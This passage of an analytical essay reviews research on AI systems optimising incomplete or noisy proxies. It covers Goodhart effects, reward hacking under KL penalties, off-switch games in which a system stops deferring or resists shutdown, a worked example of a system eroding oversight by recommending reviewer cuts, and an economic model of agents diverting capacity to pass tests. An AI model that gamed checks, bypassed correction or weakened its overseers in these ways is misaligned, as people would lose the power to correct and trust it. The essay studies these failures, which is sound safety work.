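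Neth defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers might be worth a small drop in the significance of each one, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. He compares the condition to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that one shouldn't remove a fence before learning why somebody built it.

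He also defines two measures of how costly a proxy is:

- *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus true utility at the end.
- *Actual proxy loss* is true utility at the start minus true utility at the end.

With a floor of 0, ideal proxy loss is 2.40 from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the starting state is feasible. Ideal loss also measures how much a better objective is worth. If finding and optimising true utility would use up less than 2.40 units of utility, people should do that rather than use the proxy.

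Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since Theorem 1 shows that an attribute falls to its floor and the condition assumes that this leaves people worse off. Its advantage is that people can check it one attribute at a time. But they have to compare the present with every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor, including very prosperous ones, and prosperity can change the answer. Suppose AI raises the budget in the example from 20 units to 200. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) now raises true utility from 6 to 7.64, so people gain and Actual Balance fails. The best division would have given them 13.29, so ideal proxy loss has more than doubled, to 5.65. A growing economy can therefore make people better off while widening the gap between what they have and what they could have had.

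The same condition applies when the attribute missing from the proxy is people's power to correct AI systems. If people prefer the present to every feasible world in which that power is at its minimum, fully optimising the proxy leaves them worse off. This premise doesn't hold for someone who would give up the power for enough wealth, and it may fail for more people as the feasible worlds become richer.

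### Proxies that correlate with what people want

Many real proxies are not a subset of the things people value. A traffic planner who wants short commutes may reward high average speed because fast traffic usually means short journeys, though nobody wants speed for its own sake. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy in terms of a base policy, an existing way of acting such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is good if its reward has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

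In a traffic simulator, cars trained to maximise average speed exploited that objective by blocking the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed had been correlated with good traffic flow among human drivers, who almost never stop permanently on a ramp, but the correlation broke down once the trained cars did so.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how bad this can get. Measure the gains in true reward and in proxy reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

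true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they behave identically and grows rapidly when the new policy often does what the old one rarely did. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, true reward may have fallen by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, leaving people worse off.

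The bound requires the new policy to do only things the base policy has some chance of doing. This is a serious restriction, because people often want a powerful optimiser so that it will find strategies nobody has tried. The theorem guarantees a rise in true reward when the right-hand side is positive, but it does not guarantee that a rise is possible.

Comparing only the two policies' actions can miss harmful outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy trained to save money on insulin gives slightly less at each step than the base policy would, and over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on differences in actions can provide a general guarantee, and they also penalise differences in the situations reached. In the traffic simulator, this kept the true reward above the base policy's, whereas optimising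 speed alone made it about 25 times worse.

The resource model gives one explanation for why optimising a proxy can break its correlation with what people value. Neth notes that Theorem 1 doesn't require people to value the attributes in the proxy. If they care only about *x* and the proxy counts only *y*, the robot still drives *x* to its minimum, however well the two were correlated at the start. This assumes that *x* and *y* compete for resources. If more of *y* produced more of *x*, optimisation would preserve the correlation.

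### Proxies with random error

A proxy can also equal true utility plus an error, *P* = *U* + *E*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome can depend on how often *E* takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Stock-market returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

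Suppose a system selects answers by a score equal to true utility plus an independent error, and true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, expected true utility is half the score, so it is 5 at a score of 10 and 50 at a score of 100. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), expected true utility is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. In this second case, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields answers that are barely better than average.

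Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns for selection above a threshold, assuming that the error is independent of true utility. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, expected true utility returns to its average without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit.

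They prove similar results for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Developers usually penalise the model for straying from its original behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hoping that this will steer it away from answers that the proxy badly misjudges. With a heavy tail, this can fail completely. If the model gives an answer that scores a million once in every 100,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 10. Under a heavy tail, the original model already gives such answers now and then, so making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty. By aiming for rarer and more extreme scores, the model can keep the gain of 10 while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the tail were exponential, the penalty would not shrink towards zero.

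The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, but it is milder than the one in Theorem 2. True utility ends up no better than the original model's, so people have wasted the training but are otherwise no worse off. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under the usual penalty, training would move the model far from its starting point.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which predict people's ratings. Most of their tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. Both models are small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters. Light tails help only if the error is unrelated to true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They give an example in which the average error is zero for every level of true utility, but all the errors fall on answers of middling quality. Selecting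 for high scores then picks out middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. The paper gives the limit of expected true utility as 0. I calculate 1, but the limit is finite either way.

A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the proxy score, but the cap may distort the objective. For example, a trading agent whose penalty for losses is capped has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

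### Proxies that pass an accuracy test

Developers might instead test a system's values before release. Cross and colleagues ask which tests would exclude every catastrophic proxy. They call a proxy catastrophic only if optimising it drives expected true utility to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation.

In a railway example, an AI agent controls two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning, depending on which one, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent gives the crash a value of 1 but agrees with people on the other three outcomes, so it passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of outcomes. With 20 switches there are about a million outcomes, so the tolerance would have to be below one in a million to catch an agent that is wrong about only one of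 them.

The requirement loosens if people regard some outcomes as perfect. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a catastrophic proxy must also underrate every perfect outcome. If 10 outcomes in 100 are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value, any tolerance below 11 per cent is enough to rule out such a proxy. No tolerance is enough in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues show this by taking a proxy that is accurate almost everywhere and adding a spike at the worst state, so thin that random testing would almost never find it.

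The amount of harm depends on the strength of optimisation. One of their models multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by e^(*k* × proxy score), where *k* is optimising power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four railway outcomes start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at *k* = 0, 31 per cent at *k* = 1, 70 per cent at *k* = 10 and 99 per cent at *k* = 50.

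A test of the proxy's largest error would give a guarantee about the loss from optimizing it. If the proxy is within *ε* of true utility in every state, the state it scores highest is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, because the proxy's score can be at most *ε* too high for the first and *ε* too low for the second. But developers would have to check every state, and Laidlaw and colleagues find that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some of them.

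Another test is whether the system values every attribute that people do. The restaurant example showed that a system can pass this test and still sacrifice customer satisfaction to serve more meals. But it is much harder for such a system to bring about the worst feasible state. Cross and colleagues prove that this is possible only if there is a feasible state that, compared with any other, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. They call worlds like this possible but "not terribly natural". The restaurant doesn't meet the condition, since it could always serve fewer meals to equally unhappy customers. Listing every attribute therefore prevents some of the worst outcomes, even if the weights are badly wrong.

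### One utility function, no uncertainty and no stopping

Theorem 2 also assumes that people share one utility function. Suppose one resident values happiness and beauty equally, and her neighbour values a point of beauty only a tenth as much as a point of happiness. Both start with 3 points of each, and the floor is 0. Maximising happiness lowers her utility from 6 to 4.25 and raises his from 3.3 to 4.25. He would lose only if the floor were below about −10, so over a wide range of floors, maximising the proxy benefits him at her expense.

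Neth's conditions require less agreement about utility numbers. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, whereas compactness can change if someone assigns different numbers to the same ranking. These conditions don't resolve disagreements about the ranking itself. One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper doubted that a single unchanging function could represent broad human preferences.

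Uncertainty is easier to add. The theorems still hold when Neth replaces the amount of each attribute with its expected amount, but this assumes people don't care how attributes vary together. Under that assumption, a village that has only food on half its days and only water on the rest is as well off as one that has the same average amounts of both every day.

The assumption of unlimited optimisation matters more. At (3, 3), people start with four unused units. If the robot spends those first and then takes from beauty, true utility rises from 6 to 6.58, then falls back to 6 when happiness reaches 4. By then the robot has achieved four-fifths of the happiness gain that is possible with a floor of 0. The last fifth lowers true utility by 1.75 points.

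The model also assumes that only the robot changes the world. In practice, residents might plant trees as fast as a system's neglect kills them, and Neth accepts that such outside changes could keep unmentioned attributes above their floors. But he warns against relying on this, because outside changes can just as easily push the world into states where the proxy is no longer a good guide.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
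|---|---|
| Some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor | People may lose little or even gain, depending on where they start |
| True utility can fall without limit | Theorem 2 fails and losses are limited, but the final state can still be close to the worst possible |
| All attributes compete for resources | The robot may preserve an unmentioned attribute that helps it raise the proxy |
| The resource limit is fixed | Growth can leave people better off than before, while the gap to the best outcome widens |
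| The proxy omits attributes | Wrong weights can still cause harm, but rarely the worst feasible outcome |
| The proxy counts things people value | A merely correlated proxy is safe only near the behaviour for which the correlation held |
| The proxy contains no random error | Independent light-tailed error can leave large gains, while heavy-tailed error can erase them |
| People share one utility function | Some people can gain while others lose |
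| There is no uncertainty | The theorems hold for expected amounts, if people don't care how attributes vary together |
| The proxy never changes | The guarantee of harm disappears, and the outcome depends on how well people correct the objective |
| Optimisation continues without limit | The process may stop while people are still better off |
| The AI system is the only source of change | Other people's actions may protect unmentioned attributes, or make the proxy less accurate |
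| Only the long run matters | The theorems give no date for the harm, and people may gain for a long time first |

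## Can people keep control by correcting the objective as they go?

Theorem 2 assumes that people choose a proxy once and leave the robot alone. Companies usually watch what a system does, revise its objective and sometimes withdraw it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such corrections to their model and find that an incomplete proxy can then leave people better off, and in one version as well off as resources allow. These results are about true utility, and they assume that the robot accepts every correction. The off-switch game is a separate model of when an AI system has a reason to accept a correction, so it bears directly on people's power to correct.

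### Holding unmentioned attributes constant

The simplest remedy is to let the robot change only the attributes in its proxy and require it to leave all the others at their starting values. People choose a proxy that matches true utility while those other attributes stay fixed, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2).

In the content feed, the robot can then use only the spare capacity, so true utility rises from 18 to 19.5 and stays there. The rule prevents the later decline, but it also blocks the useful transfers that would have brought true utility to 20.

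Designers have to tell the robot to preserve things they haven't listed, which is difficult. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A general penalty would also discourage large changes that people want.

### Reviews at regular intervals

The other remedy lets the human intervene at fixed intervals. She looks at what the robot has done so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

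Correcting the objective along the way achieves nothing if the robot may behave as badly as the original model allows. It could cut diversity and well-being to zero almost at once while adding a hundredth of a point to revenue. The proxy would rise, but true utility would fall from 18 to about 6 before anyone checked. Against the worst possible robot, the human's best policy is to switch it off immediately, which yields a gain of zero (Proposition 3).

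Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. It may still reduce well-being, but only when doing so increases revenue or engagement quality, and only as much as that increase requires. A feed that accidentally harms its community without increasing revenue violates this assumption.

With an efficient robot, the human can choose a proxy that is safe for a while by including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, where an extra unit of resources adds the most utility. By Theorem 3, any increase in this proxy increases true utility close enough to the current state. In the content feed, these attributes are initially revenue and engagement quality, which are about twice as sensitive as the other two. If the designers had chosen diversity and well-being instead, the robot's first transfers would have destroyed about twice as much utility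 as they created.

The guarantee holds only locally, so the timing of reviews matters. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by half a point a month. After four months, all four attributes equal 5 and true utility is at its maximum of 20. If the human reviews the robot then, they find the sensitivities equal and switch it off. If the first review comes after eight months, revenue and engagement quality are at 7, the other two attributes are at 1, and true utility is 16, lower than when the robot started. True utility was still 18.6 after seven months, so most of the drop from 20 happened in the last month.

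Speeding up the robot has the same effect as delaying the review. If the robot moved twice as fast, true utility would also be 16 at the four-month review that was perfectly timed for the slower robot. Proposition 4 gives the general condition that the robot's top speed multiplied by the time between reviews must be less than the distance over which Theorem 3's guarantee holds. A company therefore weakens its oversight if it installs a faster optimiser but still reviews it quarterly.

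In this model a late review does no permanent harm. At month eight the human can make diversity and well-being the new proxy, and if those recover at half a point a month, the feed is back at 20 by month sixteen. True utility is below its starting level for a little over three months. Real losses may not fully reverse, because users who have left a hostile forum don't all come back when the ranking improves.

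Reviews alone may also fail to reach the best state. Suppose the efficient robot takes only from diversity. It reaches a point where revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all 4.62, well-being is still 6, and true utility is 19.86. Three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two, so Theorem 3 no longer applies.

Proposition 5 solves this problem by combining the two remedies. At each review the human gives the robot a proxy containing the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. The robot can then only move resources to where they do more good. Starting from the original feed, and with each round running to completion, a proxy of revenue and diversity brings both to 5.24 and true utility to 19.49. A proxy of engagement quality and well-being then raises true utility to 19.97. Two more rounds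 even out the remaining differences and bring it to exactly 20. In general, the process converges to the best feasible state if each additional unit of an attribute adds no more utility, and takes no fewer resources, than the one before.

### What the reviewers have to know

Neth objects that people who could follow this procedure would hardly need a proxy, because it requires the measurements whose absence led them to use one. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how true utility responds to each attribute to calculate sensitivities, and they must check that the attributes left out of the proxy stay constant.

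The objection is strong against Proposition 5 and somewhat weaker against Theorem 3. To apply Theorem 3, people need to know which attributes matter most at the margin today and how much small changes in them are worth. They don't need a full account of what they want in every possible world. A forum's members can often tell a surveyor that they would give up some clicks for a friendlier tone. But if nobody has found a way to measure well-being, people won't notice when it becomes the attribute that matters most at the margin.

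Neth suggests a less demanding rule. People choose the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule prevents a long decline, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, since true utility may fall from the start.

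In the content feed example, monthly checks would work well. True utility is 20 in month four and 19.9 in month five, so people would stop the system after losing only 0.1. But if the figures arrive three months late, people won't learn of the fall until month eight, when true utility is down to 16. Neth acknowledges that effects may be delayed, and that it can be hard to tell whether the system caused a decline. A feed might be improving a community while an unrelated political crisis makes its members miserable, and the rule would switch off a system that was helping.

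### The off-switch game

All these procedures fail if the system prevents people from using them, and a robot with a fixed proxy would score higher by doing so. If the content feed is switched off at month four, its proxy stays at 10, whereas it would reach 14.1 if the feed kept running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution depends on a robot that doesn't hinder changes to its objective, but they don't model why a robot would allow those changes.

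*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. When considering an action, the robot can take it immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which yields zero utility, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, deferring to her is worth 6 on average, because she approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is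 strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, and it stops being the robot's best option once *e* exceeds 0.4. The table extends the example to more confident robots.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
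|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

If wrongly stopping an action is as bad as wrongly allowing it, the robot defers only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be. A robot that is certain of its objective, such as one that treats its proxy as the full objective, expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and to lose by deferring to a fallible one.

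The result changes when the stakes are unequal. If the bad outcome were −500 instead of −10, a robot that was 99 per cent confident would still defer to a human who was wrong a third of the time. A robot can therefore be quite confident and still defer, as long as it gives real weight to the possibility of a disaster.

A fixed error rate is a crude description of human judgement. It amounts to a person who, with probability *e*, picks whichever option is worse for her, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls a similar assumption in an earlier model counterintuitive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler one, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

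*σ*² × (responsiveness of the human's approval to the action's value) − |*μ*| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The incentive is stronger when uncertainty is greater and when the human's approval depends closely on how good the action is. If she pressed the switch at random, the responsiveness would be zero and only the loss would remain. The paper's example of justified disobedience is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

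Designers can't simply make every system very uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. This loss would directly affect commercial developers.

In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources and then decide for itself.

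### When uncertainty does not produce obedience

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a small chance of human error can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking.

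The threshold is so low because Rob expects a mistake to do little harm. If Alice dislikes the hotel, she loses only 5 on average, so her veto is worth very little to him. This isn't alarming by itself, since few people want an assistant to ask about everything, but it becomes dangerous if Rob underestimates how bad the outcome could be.

Neth also shows that Rob can learn from Alice's answer without deferring to it. If the error rate is above the same 1.2 per cent threshold, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing Alice refuse. At a 5 per cent error rate, her refusal lowers his estimate of the hotel's value to about 11, but he still books because that is above zero. Neth doubts that designers can remove this problem by making the system assume that answers are never misleading, because people do mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves, and such a system would perform poorly at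 many tasks.

Some systems might even avoid the information. In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information never hurts, but it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated system should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly.

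A more basic problem arises if the system is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a system that has to learn one fact about what the human wants. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the system value the risky action at either 2 or 54.

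The faulty system is still uncertain, but both of its possible values for the risky action are higher than 1, so nothing the human tells it can affect what it does. In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, and these cases contribute a loss of 2.5 to her average payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she expects to lose overall whatever advice she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it.

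The human does better if designers hard-code obedience to the switch. She can recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one anyway. This gives her 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the expected loss returns. Carey considers giving the system extra reward for accepting shutdown. If the extra reward is large, even a working system shuts itself down. If it exactly makes up for the reward lost through shutdown, it fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings a small advantage. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

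An incomplete proxy can produce the same failure as Carey's sign error. Suppose a content feed is built with uncertainty about how people weigh revenue against engagement quality, but none of its possible objectives includes well-being. Continuing to optimise scores well under all of them. If people switch the feed off because well-being is collapsing, its model can explain that decision only as human error. Uncertainty about the objective makes a system more correctable only if it covers the attribute people are worried about.

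### An AI system that knows more than its overseer

Even a system with the right objective may bypass a perfectly rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a case where each side has private information. In one example, a human who wants to delete some files knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

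| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it yields +2, so the expected payoff is 1. The pair does best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the payoff to 1.75. Running legacy code without asking does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake, and the human can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

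Human welfare has gone up by three-quarters, but the human has lost her veto in half of all cases. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. Otherwise, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people modify it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves as a general result that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, meaning a system can have either without the other. Evidence that a system makes people better off is therefore not evidence that they can still correct it.

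### The power to correct as an unmentioned attribute

Theorem 1 still links welfare to influence, because it applies to people's power to correct the objective if keeping that power uses resources and the proxy leaves that power out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not draw this inference themselves, and its strength depends on how well those two conditions describe a real organisation.

The remedies depend on this power, which sets it apart from other attributes. Suppose the content feed's owner employs four people to review it, and one person working alone would need twelve months to finish a review. The system also advises on staffing, and the owner judges its advice by the proxy. Dismissing a reviewer frees money for something that raises revenue. The table uses the same half-point-a-month path as before and ignores the small effect of the saved salaries.

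| Reviewers | Months until the first review | True utility at that review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 0 | No review | 14.1 in the long run, with nobody to correct it |

The first dismissal looks like an improvement, and the second does almost no harm. The third delays the review until after the system does serious damage, and the fourth removes the means of repairing it. The owner could have reversed any of these steps at the time. The system only had to find a use for the reviewers' salaries that scored better on the proxy, without resisting anyone or representing the reviewers as a threat.

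The off-switch game supports a similar conclusion when consulting the human reduces the payoff. Garber and colleagues note that the standard results assume no such reduction, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, deferring to a perfect overseer gives an expected payoff 4 higher than acting at once. If consulting her reduces the payoff by more than 4, a robot that serves her faithfully will stop asking. Each decision not to ask may be right, but the overseer will get little practice.

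The inference fails if oversight also raises the proxy. Engineers who understand a ranking system well enough to correct it may also keep it running and earning money, in which case retaining them raises the revenue the system maximises. The inference also fails if the system can't divert the resources used for oversight, as with a regulator funded by taxes. Owners could add oversight to the proxy, but they would need a good measure of it, since a system rewarded for the number of completed reviews could encourage many shallow ones. Whether firms would pay for adequate checks depends partly on who bears the losses when a system goes wrong.

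If the law required at least two reviewers, the system could not gain by recommending fewer, and the first review would still come at six months, with true utility at 19.5. But the legal minimum would have to rise with the speed of the system. If the feed optimised twice as fast, true utility would already have fallen to 14.1 by the first review with two reviewers, and it would take at least four for the first review to come while true utility was still above 18.

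## Do market prices restrain an AI that diverts its owner's resources?

Reviews and off switches protect people only if somebody uses them. Market prices might restrain an AI system even when nobody is watching, because the computing capacity it wastes could have earned money. Pinter built a model to find out how much protection this gives. His working paper, dated 25 November 2026, has not been peer reviewed. Its views are his own, not those of the Bank for International Settlements, where he works.

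Because the model tracks diversion, it can show people losing the use of computing capacity. Their share of income cannot fall in the model, since they receive all income whatever the agents do.

### Profit against a proxy score

The economy consists of many identical firms, each too small to affect wages or the overall level of risk. Every firm has AI capacity *A*, and its AI agent splits this between useful work *a* and an unauthorised task *b*:

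*A* = *a* + *b*

In Pinter's running example, a software firm's agent uses some of its computing time to pass the firm's tests without delivering working software. An honest debugging attempt that fails doesn't count as diversion.

After the agent has committed its capacity, the owner hires labour *L* and produces output according to a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics:

*y* = *z* × *L*^ℓ × *a*^γ

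Here *z* is productivity. One per cent more labour raises output by about ℓ per cent, and one per cent more useful capacity raises it by about γ per cent. The exponents ℓ and γ add to less than 1, so doubling both inputs less than doubles output. The supply of labour is fixed, and the wage adjusts until firms want to hire exactly that amount.

Once production is over, a common loss may strike the whole economy and leave people with only a fraction *ρ* of their income. Its probability depends on total diversion *X*:

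*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*)

The number *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. The formula follows if diversion causes incidents at random, at a rate proportional to *X*, and each incident has the same chance of spreading to everyone. Then *q* is the probability that at least one incident spreads. As an example of how far a single failure can spread, Pinter cites a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. After the update, researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied.

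Taking this risk into account, people expect to keep a fraction *m(X)* = 1 − *q* + *ρq* of their income. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

*J* = *m(X)* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f(b)*

where Π is the firm's profit before any loss and *f(b)* is the proxy score from the unauthorised task:

*f(b)* = *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b₀*)

The weight *ψ* represents the degree of misalignment. Because of the logarithm, each further point of apparent achievement takes more of the firm's capacity than the last. With *A* = 1 and *b₀* = 0.1, raising the logarithm from 0 to 1 takes 17 per cent of that capacity, and raising it from 1 to 2 takes another 47 per cent.

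The agent's objective therefore includes the profit the owner wants, whereas the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omit some attributes altogether. But the agent trades that profit off against something worthless to the owner.

Moving a little capacity from useful work to the unauthorised task costs the agent the expected profit from that capacity, *m* times the marginal profit Π_*a*. It gains the slope of the proxy score, *ψ*/(*b₀* + *b*). The agent keeps moving capacity as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so it stops where

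*m(X)* × Π_*a* = *ψ* / (*b₀* + *b*)

The agent diverts nothing if it would lose more than it gained by diverting even the first small amount. When no other agent diverts either, this condition holds if *ψ* is at most γ*Tb₀A*^(γ−1), where *T* combines productivity and the supply of labour. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective and still do only what its owner wants.

### How diversion makes useful capacity more valuable

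Suppose that *A* = *T* = 1, ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, and that every agent diverts half its capacity. Output is 13 per cent lower than with no diversion. Firms want fewer workers at the old wage, so the wage also falls by 13 per cent. Total profit falls too, but the marginal profit from useful capacity rises by 74 per cent, because useful capacity is now scarce and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. An agent therefore gives up more profit with each further unit of capacity it diverts.

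Pinter calls this price discipline. He says its closest precedent is Legros and Newman's (2013) model of firms' boundaries in *A Price Theory of Vertical and Lateral Integration*. In that model, integrated firms coordinate production better than separate ones, but integration has private costs. More firms integrate when the price of their output rises. In both models, a market price influences a decision that a contract doesn't settle.

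In this example, however, the fall in the wage accounts for only a small part of the restraint. If the wage had stayed the same, the marginal profit from useful capacity would still have risen by 59 per cent, because each firm has diminishing returns to that capacity. The fall in the wage adds the other 15 percentage points.

### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

In the agent's objective, *m* multiplies profit but not the proxy score. As total diversion rises, a common loss becomes more likely and people expect to keep less of their income. Useful work then counts for less, while passing the firm's tests counts for as much as before, so agents divert more and raise the risk further. The common risk gives no single agent a reason to hold back, because one agent's diversion is too small to affect it.

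The feedback gain Γ measures the strength of this loop. If agents come to expect slightly more total diversion, Γ is the extra diversion they choose for each extra unit they expect. It is the product of two quantities. One is *e*, the proportional fall in *m* for each extra unit of diversion. The other is *K*, the extra diversion that results from a proportional fall in *m* once the wage has adjusted. Pinter shows that

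Γ = *eK* = *e* / [(1 − γ)/*a* + 1/(*b₀* + *b*)]

The restraints on diversion are in the denominator. One, (1 − γ)/*a*, grows as useful capacity becomes scarce. Another, 1/(*b₀* + *b*), is the rate at which the marginal proxy score declines, and it shrinks as diversion grows.

If Γ is below 1, each increase in diversion leads to a smaller one, and the total is 1/(1 − Γ) times the first. At Γ = 0.58, for example, the risk loop multiplies the initial increase by 2.4. If Γ is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before. If agents kept revising their forecasts to match the diversion their last forecast had produced, even the smallest error would move them away from a point where Γ is above 1.

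### One economy with three possible outcomes

An equilibrium is a level of diversion that agents would choose if they expected exactly that much diversion. If *m* never changed, the model would have exactly one equilibrium. With the risk loop, it can have as many as three. Pinter illustrates this with *A* = *T* = 1, ℓ = 0.4, γ = 0.2, *b₀* = 0.1, *ψ* = 0.023, *ξ* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.01.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
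|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Fraction of income people expect to keep (*m*) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Expected human consumption | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Marginal profit from useful capacity, before any loss | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Marginal proxy score | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
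| Feedback gain Γ | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.38 |

Scarcity raises the marginal profit from useful capacity, as the theory of price discipline predicts. This profit is five times as high in the high-diversion equilibrium as in the low-diversion one. But people in the high-diversion equilibrium expect to keep only about a fortieth as much of each unit of income, so the agent's reward for an extra unit of useful work is 87 per cent lower.

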